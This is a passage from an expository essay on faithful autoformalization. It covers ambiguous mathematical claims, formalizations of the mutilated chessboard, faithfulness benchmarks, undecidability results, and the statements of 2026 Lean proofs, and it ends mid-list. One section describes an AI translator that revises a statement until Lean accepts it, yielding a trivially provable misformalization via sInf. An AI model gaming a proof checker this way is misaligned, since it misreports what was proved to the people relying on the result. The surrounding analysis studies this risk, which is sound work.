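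## Claims with several faithful readings, and the view that formalizing revises them

People agreed that the exercise was never meant to cover n = 0, but an author's meaning is not always so easy to settle. An author may use a word that has two precise senses, rely on a convention that the reader doesn't know, or never have thought about the doubtful case. The claim may then have several faithful formal versions that aren't equivalent, and nobody can pick the right one without first choosing a reading.

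### Where the readings come from

Some words have more than one precise sense. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* gives the example of "positive", which can mean either greater than 0 or at least 0. French mathematicians ordinarily count 0 as *positif*. "Every positive number has a reciprocal" is true if "positive" excludes 0 and false if it includes 0. Vaguer phrases, such as "almost all", can also have more than one precise sense. "Almost all whole numbers are composite" is true if it means that the share of composite numbers below N approaches 1 as N grows, but false if it means that all but finitely many are composite, because there are infinitely many primes.

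Other claims leave the scope of a phrase unclear. The same paper includes an example from research on how people understand temporal logic, a formal language for claims about the order of events. "The red light is on until the blue light comes on" requires the red light to be on beforehand, but competent readers could differ on whether it must go off when the blue one comes on. Mathematical English has similar problems with quantifiers. "There is a prime larger than n for every n" could mean that a single prime is larger than every number, or that each number has some larger prime. Mathematicians choose the sensible reading without noticing the absurd one, but this habit helps less when nobody knows which readings are true.

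Context can also determine a meaning that the sentence leaves open. In *Linear Algebra Done Right*, Sheldon Axler says early on that F stands for either the real or the complex numbers, and later exercises rely on this. The ProofNet collection included a formal version of one such exercise that covered only the complex numbers. Experts who later revised the collection judged it unfaithful and replaced it with a version that covers both. Someone who read only the exercise could not have known that the real case was missing.

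Finally, people may disagree about which kind of mathematics a sentence belongs to. In the mailing-list discussion that Chow started, Andrej Bauer offered the sentence "All real functions are continuous". Classical mathematicians refute it with a function that is 0 for negative numbers and 1 for all others. Constructive mathematicians accept a function only if there is a method for finding its values to any desired accuracy. Finding this function's value at x requires determining whether x is negative, and no fixed number of digits will settle that if x is 0 or extremely close to it. Bauer's sentence is a theorem in some kinds of constructive mathematics.

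Bauer's other examples were that {0} differs from the set of real numbers whose square is 0, and that there are only countably many countable subsets of the natural numbers. The usual axioms of set theory refute all three sentences. One can still translate a sentence S indirectly, as the claim that S holds in some model, but Bauer questioned whether this preserves the mathematical content. The indirect version is about a model, whereas the constructive mathematician was talking about real numbers.

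These problems need different remedies. The author can explain what "positive" meant, and readers can find the meaning of F in the textbook's earlier chapters. Bauer's sentence needs no such explanation, because the constructive mathematician knows exactly what it means. Instead, the two sides have to agree on a kind of mathematics before they can compare translations.

### The mutilated chessboard

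Formalizers have to make choices even when nobody finds a claim ambiguous. In 1946 the philosopher Max Black published a puzzle about whether 31 dominoes, each covering exactly two adjacent squares, can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two diagonally opposite corner squares are removed. They cannot, because the removed squares have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and every domino covers one of each.

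John McCarthy (1964), one of the founders of artificial intelligence, made the puzzle a challenge for theorem-proving programs. The impossibility is easy to state in first-order logic, McCarthy observed, but the usual argument about colours does not readily translate into it. Many people have since formalized the puzzle. McCarthy (2001), in *The Mutilated Checkerboard in Set Theory*, wrote a version in a few lines. Paulson, in *A Simple Formalization and Proof for the Mutilated Chess Board*, used Isabelle. Tanswell (2012), in *Proof and Prejudice*, wrote a version for Naproche, a proof assistant that accepts a restricted form of English, although Naproche could not yet run it. De Lon, Koepke and Lorenzen (2021), in *A Natural Formalization of the Mutilated Checkerboard Problem in Naproche*, produced one that it does check. They made these choices:

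| | Squares | Covering | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy | pairs of numbers from 0 to 7 | a set of disjoint dominoes whose union is the mutilated board | even or odd sum of the two numbers |
| Paulson | pairs of numbers, on a board of any even height and width | the result of adding disjoint dominoes one at a time | even or odd sum |
| Tanswell | pairs of numbers from 0 to 7 | a division of the mutilated board into pairs of adjacent squares | even or odd sum |
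| De Lon and colleagues | pairs of symbols, a to h and 1 to 8 | a family of disjoint dominoes that contains exactly the board's squares | axioms about which squares are black or white |

None of these versions includes the number 31, although it matters in Black's puzzle. Thirty-one dominoes can cover 62 squares only if no two overlap and none hangs over an edge or a missing corner. With unlimited dominoes that could overlap, covering the board would be easy, because every remaining square has a neighbour. Instead of stating the number, the formalizers required the dominoes to be disjoint and on the board. This preserves the puzzle, but a phrase-by-phrase comparison of the texts would show a missing number and an extra condition.

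McCarthy's board is Z₈ × Z₈. De Lon and colleagues take Z₈ to be the integers modulo 8, in which 7 + 1 = 0. If distances are also calculated modulo 8, the two end squares of each row become adjacent, so a domino can cover both. McCarthy probably didn't intend this, since the definition of adjacency uses the absolute value of a difference, which suggests ordinary subtraction. But the theorem is also true of the wrapped board, because 0 and 7 have different parities and the colours still alternate across the join, so proving the theorem would not establish which board it was about.

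The version by De Lon and colleagues is more general than it looks. Naproche treats the symbols 1 to 8 as new names, and no axiom requires them to name different things. A board with only four squares satisfies all the axioms if 1, 3, 5 and 7 name one row, 2, 4, 6 and 8 name the other, and the letters name two columns in the same alternating way. Hardly anyone would object, since the theorem, like Paulson's, covers the real chessboard along with other boards.

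Assuming facts about colours instead of deriving them is riskier. Suppose the formalizers had accidentally declared the removed corner h8 white. It is 14 steps from a1, which they declared black, so the axiom that adjacent squares have opposite colours would make it black too. Naproche could then prove anything from this contradiction, including the intended theorem. De Lon and colleagues address this risk by noting that their axioms are true of an ordinary board and finite sets, and that standard set theory can prove them.

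Paulson's definition builds a covering by adding dominoes one at a time, so every covering is finite. This makes no difference on a finite board, because the dominoes in any tiling can be laid down in some order. But Paulson also remarks that dominoes can tile an infinite chessboard even with one black square missing, which is true in the ordinary sense of "tile" and false under Paulson's Isabelle definition. Both definitions are faithful to Black's puzzle, but only the one that allows infinitely many dominoes would be faithful to Paulson's remark.

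Tanswell concluded that a formalizer partly decides a puzzle's mathematical content, and also chooses a background theory and a definition for each concept. For instance, Tanswell ignored the area of the dominoes, but a geometer might keep it and would then have to prove that two-by-one rectangles that exactly cover the board must line up with its squares. This is good evidence that a claim need not have one correct formal statement. It is weaker evidence that the claim has many readings, because all these choices lead to the same answer for the board and dominoes that Black described. By contrast, the choice between readings of "positive" can make a true claim false.

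### Scoring a statement against several readings

Mohammad and Sheikh try to define faithfulness in a way that allows for several formal versions. For an English sentence N, they imagine a probability distribution D_N over the formal statements that competent mathematicians would accept as expressing it. A candidate F is ε-faithful if

Pr[T ⊢ F ↔ I] ≥ 1 − ε, where I is drawn from D_N.

T is again Lean with Mathlib. F must be provably equivalent to at least a share 1 − ε of the acceptable statements. People can write the same reading in different ways without lowering the score, as long as the resulting statements are provably equivalent.

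Suppose that a claim has two readings, A and B, that half of competent readers choose each, and that T does not prove them equivalent. Then F can be provably equivalent to at most one of them, since otherwise A and B would be provably equivalent to each other. The probability is therefore at most 1/2, and A and B both reach this limit. In general, the highest possible probability is the share of readers who choose the most popular reading. We therefore can't tell from a low probability alone whether the translation is bad or the sentence is ambiguous.

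Some very bad translations can also reach the limit. "Every positive number has a reciprocal" is a theorem on one reading and refutable on the other. Every theorem is provably equivalent to 2 + 2 = 4, and every refutable statement is provably equivalent to 2 + 2 = 5. If readers are evenly divided between the two readings, each equation scores one half as a translation of the claim, which is the highest score any translation can get.

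It is also unclear where the probabilities should come from. Counting readers would measure how popular each reading is. If nine in ten readers exclude 0 from the positive numbers, the version that excludes it would score 0.9 even if the author meant to include 0.

Mohammad and Sheikh's theorem on the number of probes uses a more lenient standard. It guarantees detection only for candidates that differ from every acceptable reading. This standard suits ambiguous claims better, provided that formalizers state which reading they chose.

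### Noticing that context is missing

A formalizer has to notice a choice before announcing it. In October 2026, *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* introduced FaithAlign, a benchmark of 460 pairs of informal and Lean statements. Each pair comes with the relevant passages from its source, the definitions that the Lean statement uses and, where the source leaves something open, an explicit assumption that settles it. Four experts spent about eight person-months linking phrases in the informal text to parts of the Lean code and labelling each link faithful or unfaithful. One side of a link can be empty, for example when the Lean statement omits a required condition. Of the 4,982 links, 25.5% involve context or assumptions.

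The researchers tested eight models. GPT-6 Astra judged whole statements well, with an average of 93.1% between its accuracy on faithful items and its accuracy on unfaithful ones. But it found every defect in only 34.3% of the unfaithful items, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more defects. It scored 47.8%, the best of the eight, on a measure that combines missed defects with false alarms. This measure doesn't purely reflect understanding, because it also penalizes a model for selecting different stretches of text than the annotators did. Still, Astra never linked 68.6% of the defects that involved context. Its verdict can help someone reject a bad statement, but its list of defects may be too incomplete to rely on when repairing one.

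A companion set, FaithAlign-Gap, contains 146 items without the informal context and assumptions. The annotators labelled 85 of these undecidable, meaning that reasonable readings lead to different verdicts (this is not the logician's sense of the word). The other 61 are clear enough under common conventions. Astra recognized only 28.2% of the undecidable items as undecidable, and called 46.3% unfaithful and 25.5% faithful.

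The researchers then gave Astra two versions of each undecidable item, one with context that made the Lean statement faithful and one with context that made it unfaithful. It judged both versions correctly in 96.9% of cases. For 52 of the 85 items, it judged both correctly but gave a definite verdict in all three attempts without the context. Astra could therefore handle either reading when the context specified it, but usually did not flag that the text alone allowed both. A model's confident verdict on an isolated sentence is poor evidence that the sentence has only one reading.

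### Putting one case to the author

An author who can't list the possible readings may still recognize the right one when somebody points out a case on which they differ. Monty, the system in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* from July 2026, uses this idea to translate English comments about Java programs into conditions that a computer can test. One comment concerns a method that inserts an element into a list at a given position, called the index. According to the comment, a new element should end up at the requested index whenever that index is valid. Monty proceeds as follows:

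1. A language model writes several candidate conditions.
2. A test generator runs the method on many inputs and checks whether each candidate holds.
3. A model describes each candidate in English and compares the description with the comment, clause by clause. Monty discards candidates with low scores.
4. Monty keeps the best candidate that passed the tests and the best one that failed.
5. It looks for an input on which these two disagree, and asks the programmer whether the intended condition holds there.

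One candidate required the index to be smaller than the length of the list, which wrongly excluded adding an element at the end. It scored low and was eliminated. The last two candidates differed only when the inserted element was null, Java's marker for a missing object, so that was the case to ask about.

A candidate that failed the tests can be worth keeping because it may still be what the programmer meant. Suppose that "x is positive" could mean x > 0 or x ≥ 0, and that only x ≥ 0 holds in every test. Somebody documenting a working program probably meant x ≥ 0, but somebody looking for bugs may have meant x > 0, and the failed test may have revealed one. The results are the same in both situations, so tests alone can't determine what the programmer meant. Mathematicians face a similar problem if they resolve ambiguities by choosing whichever reading is true. This works well for textbook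 theorems, but it would turn any conjecture with one true reading into a theorem.

On 39 human-written comments, the first answer from the smaller of the two main models was right 25 times and wrong 14 times. With Monty, it gave 23 right answers, 4 wrong ones, and no answer for the other 12. Most of the benefit came from withholding doubtful answers, and only a small part from the questions to the programmer. With the larger model, only 15 of the 541 tasks produced a choice between two candidates with at least one correct, and Monty ended up with a correct one in 13 of those 15.

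In these experiments, a program that already had the correct condition stood in for the programmer, so it could always answer correctly. A real programmer may never have thought about null, and would then have to decide on an answer rather than recall one. The programmer also has to decide whether one answer is enough, because a third reading may agree with the chosen candidate on null and differ elsewhere. Even if no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity, a computer that finds an informative case makes it easier for the programmer to decide what the claim should mean.

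### Formalizing as revision

If authors sometimes decide what they mean only when a formalizer asks, a formal statement can't just copy a meaning they had already settled. Some philosophers think this is normal. They hold that formalizing a claim improves it, and that we should judge the result partly by what people gain from the change.

Rudolf Carnap gave the best-known account of such improvement. He used the word "explication" for replacing an inexact concept with a new, exact one. One of his examples was "fish". People once applied the word to whales, but zoologists adopted a narrower concept because it allowed them to state more general laws. As Tanswell explains, Carnap had four requirements for the new concept:

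- Similarity: people can use it in most of the cases in which they used the old concept.
- Exactness: explicit rules govern its use.
- Fruitfulness: it helps people formulate general laws or, for a logical concept, logical theorems.
- Simplicity: it is as simple as the other requirements allow.

Carnap held that we can ask only whether an explication is satisfactory, or more satisfactory than another, and that it "makes no good sense" to ask whether it is right or wrong.

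Tanswell applies this account to the chessboard. The formalizer replaces squares with pairs of numbers and then has to explicate adjacency, colour and covering in terms that fit those pairs. The result is exact and raises new questions, such as whether a board with equal numbers of black and white squares always has a covering. It doesn't, because removing both neighbours of a corner and two squares of the opposite colour elsewhere keeps the numbers equal but leaves a corner that no domino can cover.

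The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb objected to a related proposal, that formal provability explicates informal provability, arguing that the two are too dissimilar. Tanswell replies that much of the dissimilarity arises because informal provability is vague and formal provability is precise, and an explication is supposed to make a vague notion precise. That is a fair reply about vagueness, but it doesn't justify a formal statement that changes what was already clear.

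The history of mathematics provides the best evidence for the revision view. Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* (published as a book in 1976) follows the arguments over Leonhard Euler's claim that every polyhedron satisfies V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. A cube satisfies the formula, since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cubical hollow inside it has twice as many of each, which gives 4, and a square picture frame gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Euler's examples didn't settle whether these solids are polyhedra. Mathematicians gave different answers as they worked out which solids the proof applied to, so the proof helped to shape the concept it was about. This may be a case of open texture, and if so, it makes little sense to ask which modern definition Euler's claim already contained.

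Lakatos also discussed Augustin-Louis Cauchy's 1821 theorem that the sum of a convergent series of continuous functions is continuous. The theorem is false on the usual modern reading of "convergent". Mathematicians examined why the proof failed and introduced uniform convergence, a stronger condition under which the theorem is true. Historians still disagree about whether Cauchy made a mistake or had something stronger than ordinary convergence in mind. A formalizer could state both versions in Lean, and an analyst could use the theorem, without settling that disagreement.

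In more recent accounts, the adjustment runs in both directions. Jaroslav Peregrin and Vladimír Svoboda hold that a logical formula is a good formalization of a sentence if it fits the arguments in which the sentence occurs. It should make as many good arguments valid as possible, and no bad ones. This resembles testing a statement with probes, except that a mismatch need not count against the formula. If the formula fits almost all the arguments, people may reconsider their opinion of the one it doesn't fit. Peregrin and Svoboda call the result a reflective equilibrium, in which general rules and particular judgments, each revised in light of the other, no longer conflict. Georg Brun has developed Carnap's explication along the same lines.

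Using a proof assistant can also lead mathematicians to revise an informal claim. After seeing Lean's counterexample at n = 0, whoever wrote the exercise could add "for n ≥ 1" to the English text. A formalizer who discovers that a proof never uses one of the hypotheses may persuade the theorem's author to drop that hypothesis from the published version. The informal and formal statements then match better, partly because the informal one has changed.

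### Swapping a claim for an easier one

A dishonest or careless formalizer could use the same freedom to replace a hard claim with an easy one. The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected to Carnap that answering a question about an ordinary concept by constructing a new concept changes the subject. In mathematics, that could mean proving a different theorem and calling it by the famous theorem's name.

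Carnap's requirements exclude the crudest cases. The swapped extreme value theorem is exact and simple, but it fails the requirement of similarity because nobody can use it as they use the real theorem. Subtler substitutions are harder to exclude. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and computers have confirmed this up to 4 × 10¹⁸. Suppose somebody "explicated" the conjecture as a claim about even numbers up to that limit. The new claim is exact, gives the right answer in every case anyone has checked, and is already proved. But it is plainly not Goldbach's conjecture, which is interesting because it has no upper limit. Similarity "in most cases" is therefore too weak a requirement unless one also asks what people wanted the claim for.

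Lakatos called one form of this danger "monster-barring". Whenever somebody found a solid that violated Euler's formula, defenders could keep the formula true by declaring that the solid wasn't really a polyhedron, which made the formula cover less. Later mathematicians found a better solution by generalizing the formula. For a closed surface with g holes through it, divided into faces without holes of their own, V − E + F = 2 − 2g. An ordinary cube has g = 0, which gives 2, and the picture frame has g = 1, which gives 0. The revised theorem accounts for the counterexample instead of excluding it. In Carnap's terms it is more fruitful, and it doesn't make the problem easier.

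Defenders of revision can therefore answer Strawson's objection by distinguishing what the original claim left open from what it settled. Competent people had no agreed answer about hollow cubes, so a definition could reasonably include or exclude them. They do agree that Goldbach's conjecture covers every even number greater than 2, so a formal version must cover them all. This answer is convincing, but defenders who give it can no longer judge a formalization only by how satisfactory it is. Where the original meaning is clear, a formal statement can be wrong, so people still have to judge whether it is faithful, which the revision view seemed to make unnecessary.

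Someone who chooses a reading after finding a proof will be tempted to choose the one the proof supports. Comparator's separate challenge file offers some protection against this if a person who understands the original claim writes the file before the search for a proof begins. If the search shows that a different statement would be better, the author can prove that one too, under a different name.

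## Whether resolving ambiguity is beyond any algorithm

Whoever writes the challenge file has to choose a reading of the informal claim. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that no program can always choose correctly. They prove that resolving one kind of ambiguity in mathematical texts is harder than solving the halting problem, the standard example of a problem no algorithm can solve. They conclude that faithful autoformalization is "harder than any computational problem". The theorem is correct, but the conclusion depends on what they count as an ambiguity and what they require of a translator.

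### Problems that take more than one limit

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program ever stops. Suppose a program H solved this problem for every program. Somebody could then write a program P that runs H on P's own text, then runs forever if H outputs "stops" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". H would be wrong about P, so no such H exists.

An algorithm can still find the answer in a weaker sense. It runs the program one step at a time, guessing "no" after each step until the program stops and "yes" from then on. The guesses change at most once and settle on the right answer. But someone who has seen a million guesses of "no" can't tell whether the next will be "yes". Problems of this kind take one limit, because the answer is the limit of a single sequence of guesses.

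It is harder to determine whether a given program runs forever on at least one input. An algorithm can take two numbers, a and b, and guess "yes" if, on some input up to a, the program hasn't stopped within b steps. If a stays fixed while b grows, the guess settles on the right answer for inputs up to a. If a then grows too, that answer settles on the right one for all inputs, so the method takes two limits, one inside the other.

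One limit isn't enough. Suppose an algorithm G produced, for every program, a series of guesses that settled on the right answer. Let P be a program that, on input n, runs G on P's own text and stops at the first "yes" after the nth guess. If the guesses settle on "yes", P stops on every input, so the right answer is "no". If they settle on "no", P runs forever on every large enough input, so the right answer is "yes". In both cases, G settles on the wrong answer for P.

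The Solvability Complexity Index of a problem is the smallest number of nested limits that solves it. Hansen introduced the index in 2011 for problems in numerical analysis. For yes-or-no questions about natural numbers, it fits an older classification called the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts questions by the quantifiers that precede a condition a program can check in finite time.

| Class | Quantifiers | Example | Limits |
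|---|---|---|---|
| Decidable | none needed | Does the program stop on input n within 1,000 steps? | 0 |
| Σ₁ | there is an s | Does the program stop on input n? | 1 |
| Σ₂ | there is an n such that for all s | Is there an input on which the program never stops? | 2 |
| Σ₃ | there is an m such that for all n there is an s | Does the program stop on every input beyond some point? | 3 |

Logicians also imagine an oracle, a device that correctly answers every question about whether a program halts. An algorithm with such an oracle can solve exactly the problems that take at most one limit, so it cannot solve the Σ₂ example. There are infinitely many classes of still harder problems above that.

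### A number that may not exist

In Bastounis and colleagues' example, an author lists all the polynomials with integer coefficients in k + 1 variables as p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on. The author picks one of them, pₑ, and defines nₑ as the least natural number n for which the equation

pₑ(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers, which here include 0. The author then defines rₑ = 1/(nₑ + 1) and remarks that obviously (rₑ + 1)² = rₑ² + 2rₑ + 1.

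The identity holds for every number, but rₑ may be undefined. Suppose the equation is x₁² + x₂² + x₃² − n = 0. It has solutions for n from 0 to 6 but not for 7, which is not a sum of three squares, so nₑ = 7 and rₑ = 1/8. With a fourth square there is always a solution, because every natural number is a sum of four squares, as Joseph-Louis Lagrange proved in 1770. So there is no nₑ, and rₑ is undefined. The paper gives an example that is easier to check, x₁ + x₂ − n = 0, which always has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so again there is no nₑ.

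The text is ambiguous in the theorem's sense because it presupposes that nₑ exists, and a reader can't always tell whether it does. Bastounis and colleagues hold that the text has a faithful translation if rₑ is defined and none if it isn't. The algorithm is given the number e, which determines the whole text. It must always stop and correctly output either a faithful translation or a statement that the text cannot be translated. They prove that no algorithm can do this for every e when k is at least 9, even with an oracle for the halting problem.

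The proof turns questions about programs into questions about nₑ:

1. Take any program. By a theorem that Yuri Matiyasevich completed in 1970, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, one can compute a polynomial q such that q(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0 has a solution in natural numbers exactly when the program stops on input n. (The theorem settled Hilbert's tenth problem, which had asked for a method of deciding whether such equations have solutions. Later work reduced the number of unknowns to nine.)
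2. Search the author's list for q by comparing coefficients, and let e be its position.
3. For this e, nₑ is the least input on which the program never stops. It therefore exists exactly when there is such an input.

A translator that met all the requirements would thus answer the Σ₂ question in the table for every program, which is impossible.

To construct problems that need more limits, Bastounis and colleagues replace "has no solution" with conditions that have more quantifiers. For instance, nₑ could be the least n such that for every z the equation pₑ(n, z, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has a solution. Whether such an n exists is a Σ₃ question. This gives them, for each whole number l ≥ 2, a family of texts for which the problem takes exactly l limits. No fixed number of limits is enough for all the families together, so the index of the combined problem is infinite. They use "any computational problem"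 to mean any problem with a finite index.

### Whether the text is ambiguous

The combined problem is as hard as deciding, for every sentence of arithmetic, whether it is true. That is a surprising thing to require of a translator. Someone can translate Goldbach's conjecture into Lean without knowing whether it is true, and if it is false, the faithful translation is a false statement. "Every positive number has a reciprocal" is ambiguous because competent people could mean two different things by it. The author of the example seems to mean only one thing, namely that there is such a number nₑ and that the identity holds for the rₑ it defines. In Lean, with `B_e n` for "the equation has no solution for n", this can be written as follows:

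```
theorem identity_for_r :
    ∃ (n : ℕ) (r : ℚ), IsLeast {m | B_e m} n ∧
      r = 1 / (n + 1) ∧ (r + 1) ^ 2 = r ^ 2 + 2 * r + 1 := by
  sorry
```

A simple program can produce this for every e by inserting the right polynomial into the definition of `B_e`. The resulting statement is true for three squares, with n = 7, and false for four. The program always stops, without determining whether nₑ exists. If this counts as a faithful translation, the theorem does not rule out a faithful translator for these texts.

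One could object that the author presupposed the existence of nₑ rather than asserting it. Philosophers have had the same disagreement about "the present king of France is bald". Bertrand Russell held in 1905 that the sentence asserts, falsely, that there is such a king. Strawson replied in 1950 that it only presupposes one, and that without a king it is neither true nor false. A formalizer who agrees with Strawson can state the existence of nₑ as a separate lemma and prove the identity assuming the lemma. If the lemma is false, a reader can see which presupposition failed.

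The objection has more force when the goal is a complete translation that Lean accepts, with no "sorry" left, because some definitions can't be written down without a proof. For example, the quotient G/H of a group G by a subgroup H is a group only if H is normal, and Lean will not treat it as one without a proof that H is normal. Translating a textbook therefore includes proving that the objects it mentions exist and have the right properties, and the theorem implies that this can be arbitrarily hard. Bastounis and colleagues do mean whole texts, including every definition and proof. But a translator that gets stuck on such a proof may still understand what the text means, even though it has failed to find out whether the text is correct.

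The example also shows how a translator can dishonestly avoid the proof. Mathlib's function `sInf` returns the least element of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. A translator can define nₑ as `sInf {n | B_e n}`. For x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 the set is empty, so nₑ is 0 and rₑ is 1, and a single tactic proves the identity. An AI system that keeps revising its translation until Lean accepts it may stop at this one, which is a misformalization. This danger doesn't depend on the theorem, since it arises even for x₁ + x₂ − n = 0, which obviously always has a solution.

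*AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) prints a system prompt that forbids the AI to weaken a claim or to choose definitions that make it trivially true. If the faithful statement is too hard to prove, the AI has to keep it, leave the proof open and flag the gap, because "a faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem" (`sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof). The prompt can't guarantee that the AI obeys, but unlike revising a statement until Lean accepts it, this approach separates stating a claim from proving it.

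Even a loop that accepted only correct proofs that nₑ exists would run forever on some texts for which nₑ does exist. Otherwise it would stop exactly when nₑ exists, which would make the question of whether nₑ exists Σ₁, and the theorem rules that out. So if everything Lean proves about such equations is true, there are polynomials for which nₑ exists but Lean's axioms can't prove it.

### Comparing two formal statements

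Even if someone had resolved the ambiguity and written a perfect formal version of the informal claim, a program could not always check whether a candidate translation is equivalent to it. No algorithm decides, for every pair of statements in a theory as rich as Lean's, whether the theory proves them equivalent.

No algorithm can decide, for every pair of statements, whether Lean can prove them equivalent. This follows from the halting problem, by an argument that goes back to Church's work in 1936. Let A be the statement that a certain program stops, and let B be 0 = 0, so that Lean can prove A ↔ B exactly when it can prove A. If the program stops, Lean can prove A by following the program's steps. If it doesn't stop, Lean can't prove A, provided that Lean's axioms imply no false claims about programs stopping. An algorithm that decided equivalence would therefore decide whether any given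 program stops, which no algorithm can do.

This obstacle is milder than the one in the October paper, because the problem takes only one limit. A program can list every possible proof in turn, and if A and B are provably equivalent, it will eventually reach a proof of their equivalence. If they aren't, the search may never end. Zhang and colleagues ran into this in practice when their bounded proof search left some pairs of translations unresolved.

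Approximate methods avoid the open-ended search. *ASSESS* (2025) turns two formal statements into trees of operators and scores how similar the trees are, starting from the number of edits needed to turn one into the other. This number can always be computed, but it can be small even when the statements mean completely different things, as can happen when two quantifiers are swapped. *ASSESS* therefore adds a step meant to take account of meaning.

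Undecidability matters most for comparisons between open conjectures, because any two known theorems are equivalent anyway.

### What the worst case implies for ordinary texts

The theorem applies to algorithms that must handle every e. For any single text, some algorithm gives the right answer about nₑ, because either the program that always prints "exists" or the program that always prints "does not exist" is right. Such an algorithm also exists for any finite collection of texts, such as all the mathematics published so far. Perhaps nobody knows which program is right, but the theorem doesn't show that nobody can find out.

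The proof also gives no error rate. An algorithm that always answers must be wrong for infinitely many e, since a finite number of errors could be corrected with a list of exceptions. But those e could be an extremely small share of all cases, and the polynomials in the proof encode arbitrary computer programs, which textbook equations rarely do.

Finding proofs is a useful comparison. *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)* argues that discovering proofs will remain difficult for automated systems because it is hard to decide, in the general case, whether given axioms prove a statement. No algorithm can solve the general case for Lean. Even so, OpenAI's models proved the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension in October 2026, when people had proved it only up to dimension three. The models had to prove only that conjecture, which doesn't require a method that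 works for every conjecture. Likewise, an AI system could translate nearly every textbook faithfully even though no system can meet Bastounis and colleagues' requirements.

The failures that researchers have measured also have simpler causes. In the companion set to *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, annotators found that 424 of 1,481 links between English and Lean could not be judged without more context. Reading the surrounding passages or stating an assumption was enough to settle them, and neither requires solving a Σ₂ problem. GPT-6 Astra still overlooked most of the items that needed such context. Better training might correct this, though it could not remove the limit set by the theorem.

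Bastounis and colleagues go further, writing that methods based on guessing and checking are "doomed to mistranslate" because no AI can determine when it should refrain from translating. That holds for a system that must answer in every case. But a system that translates only when it has proved that nₑ exists, and otherwise gives no verdict, can always avoid mistranslating these texts.

### Human readers, and translators that may decline

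The only property of AI systems that the proof uses is that they are computable. If a computer could in principle simulate human reasoning, the theorem also applies to people, and no mathematician or committee of mathematicians can settle every case. Gödel doubted that the human mind is limited in this way. But anyone exempting human readers would need to show that people can settle arbitrary questions about polynomial equations, and mathematicians have spent centuries on some single equations. The theorem is therefore a poor reason to prefer human translators to AI systems, although there may be good reasons to do so.

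An earlier paper with two of the same authors, *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024), discusses how people cope with such limits. It notes that the inevitability of AI errors follows trivially from the existence of problems that no algorithm can solve. It presents its own result as a different one, about problems that an AI could always answer correctly if each came in one fixed wording, but not if it had to accept every equivalent wording.

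One of their examples is a patient who receives two treatments that deliver a drug at different rates and needs a fixed total dose in the shortest time. The answer is to use only the faster treatment, which is easy to identify if the rates are ordinary fractions. But a rate can also be described by a program that prints closer and closer approximations to it. Equal rates and slightly different ones can then look the same for arbitrarily long, so an algorithm that must eventually answer will sometimes choose the slower treatment. By their own distinction, the 2026 theorem is of the older kind, since no algorithm can solve the problem about nₑ in any wording.

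Their remedy in 2024 was to let the AI answer "I don't know", as people do. They describe an AI that takes a time limit along with the question and, within that limit, gives either a correct answer with a correct explanation or "I don't know". Given enough time, it will answer every one of their dosage problems that has a single solution. A translator could treat rₑ similarly, by searching for a proof that nₑ exists and for a proof that it doesn't, and declining if it finds neither. It would soon find that nₑ = 7 for three squares. But for some e the search would never succeed, however long it ran.

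The 2026 theorem applies only to a translator that must either translate a text or declare it untranslatable. That declaration can be wrong, unlike "I don't know", so the theorem doesn't cover a translator that may decline to answer. Bastounis and colleagues accept this. They write that a translator has to admit that in many cases it will not know whether a faithful translation is possible, and they leave the design of a trustworthy one to forthcoming articles.

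OpenAI's reported response addresses only the paper's comparison of the company's Navier-Stokes paper with its Lean code, not the theorem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

A translator can also ask the author, as Monty does. No algorithm can always recover from the sentence alone which sense of "positive" the author meant, but one question may settle it. Asking helps less with nₑ, because the author too may be unable to determine whether it exists. But the author can say whether the text was meant to assert or just assume that nₑ exists, and the translator needs only that answer to write a faithful statement.

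## How the statements of two 2026 proofs were checked

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced a proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and published a long paper and Lean code. Alpöge stated his theorem in one line and released no written argument, so only that line had to be compared with what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis. OpenAI's paper makes many intermediate claims, any of which may differ from its Lean counterpart.

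### Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge left out a written proof because a machine-generated draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. In his four-page announcement, he admits that his account of the parts Claude worked out "might make zero sense" and refers doubters to the Lean code.

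Alpöge didn't write the formal statement himself. He proved one that was already in Mathlib under the name `RiemannHypothesis`. Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations* gives it as a single line, with arrows for "implies". Laid out like the extreme value theorem, with a name for each condition, it becomes:

```
theorem riemann_hypothesis (s : ℂ)
    (zero : riemannZeta s = 0)
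    (nontrivial : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))
    (not_one : s ≠ 1) :
    s.re = 1 / 2 := by
  sorry
```

The theorem makes a claim about every s that meets the three named conditions:

- `(s : ℂ)` lets s be any complex number, that is, any number a + bi, where a is called the real part.
- `riemannZeta s = 0` limits the claim to zeros of the zeta function.
- `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so n + 1 runs through 1, 2, 3 and so on. Without this clause the statement would be false, because zeta is 0 at −2 and the real part of −2 isn't 1/2.
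- `s ≠ 1` excludes the point where zeta has no value in ordinary mathematics.
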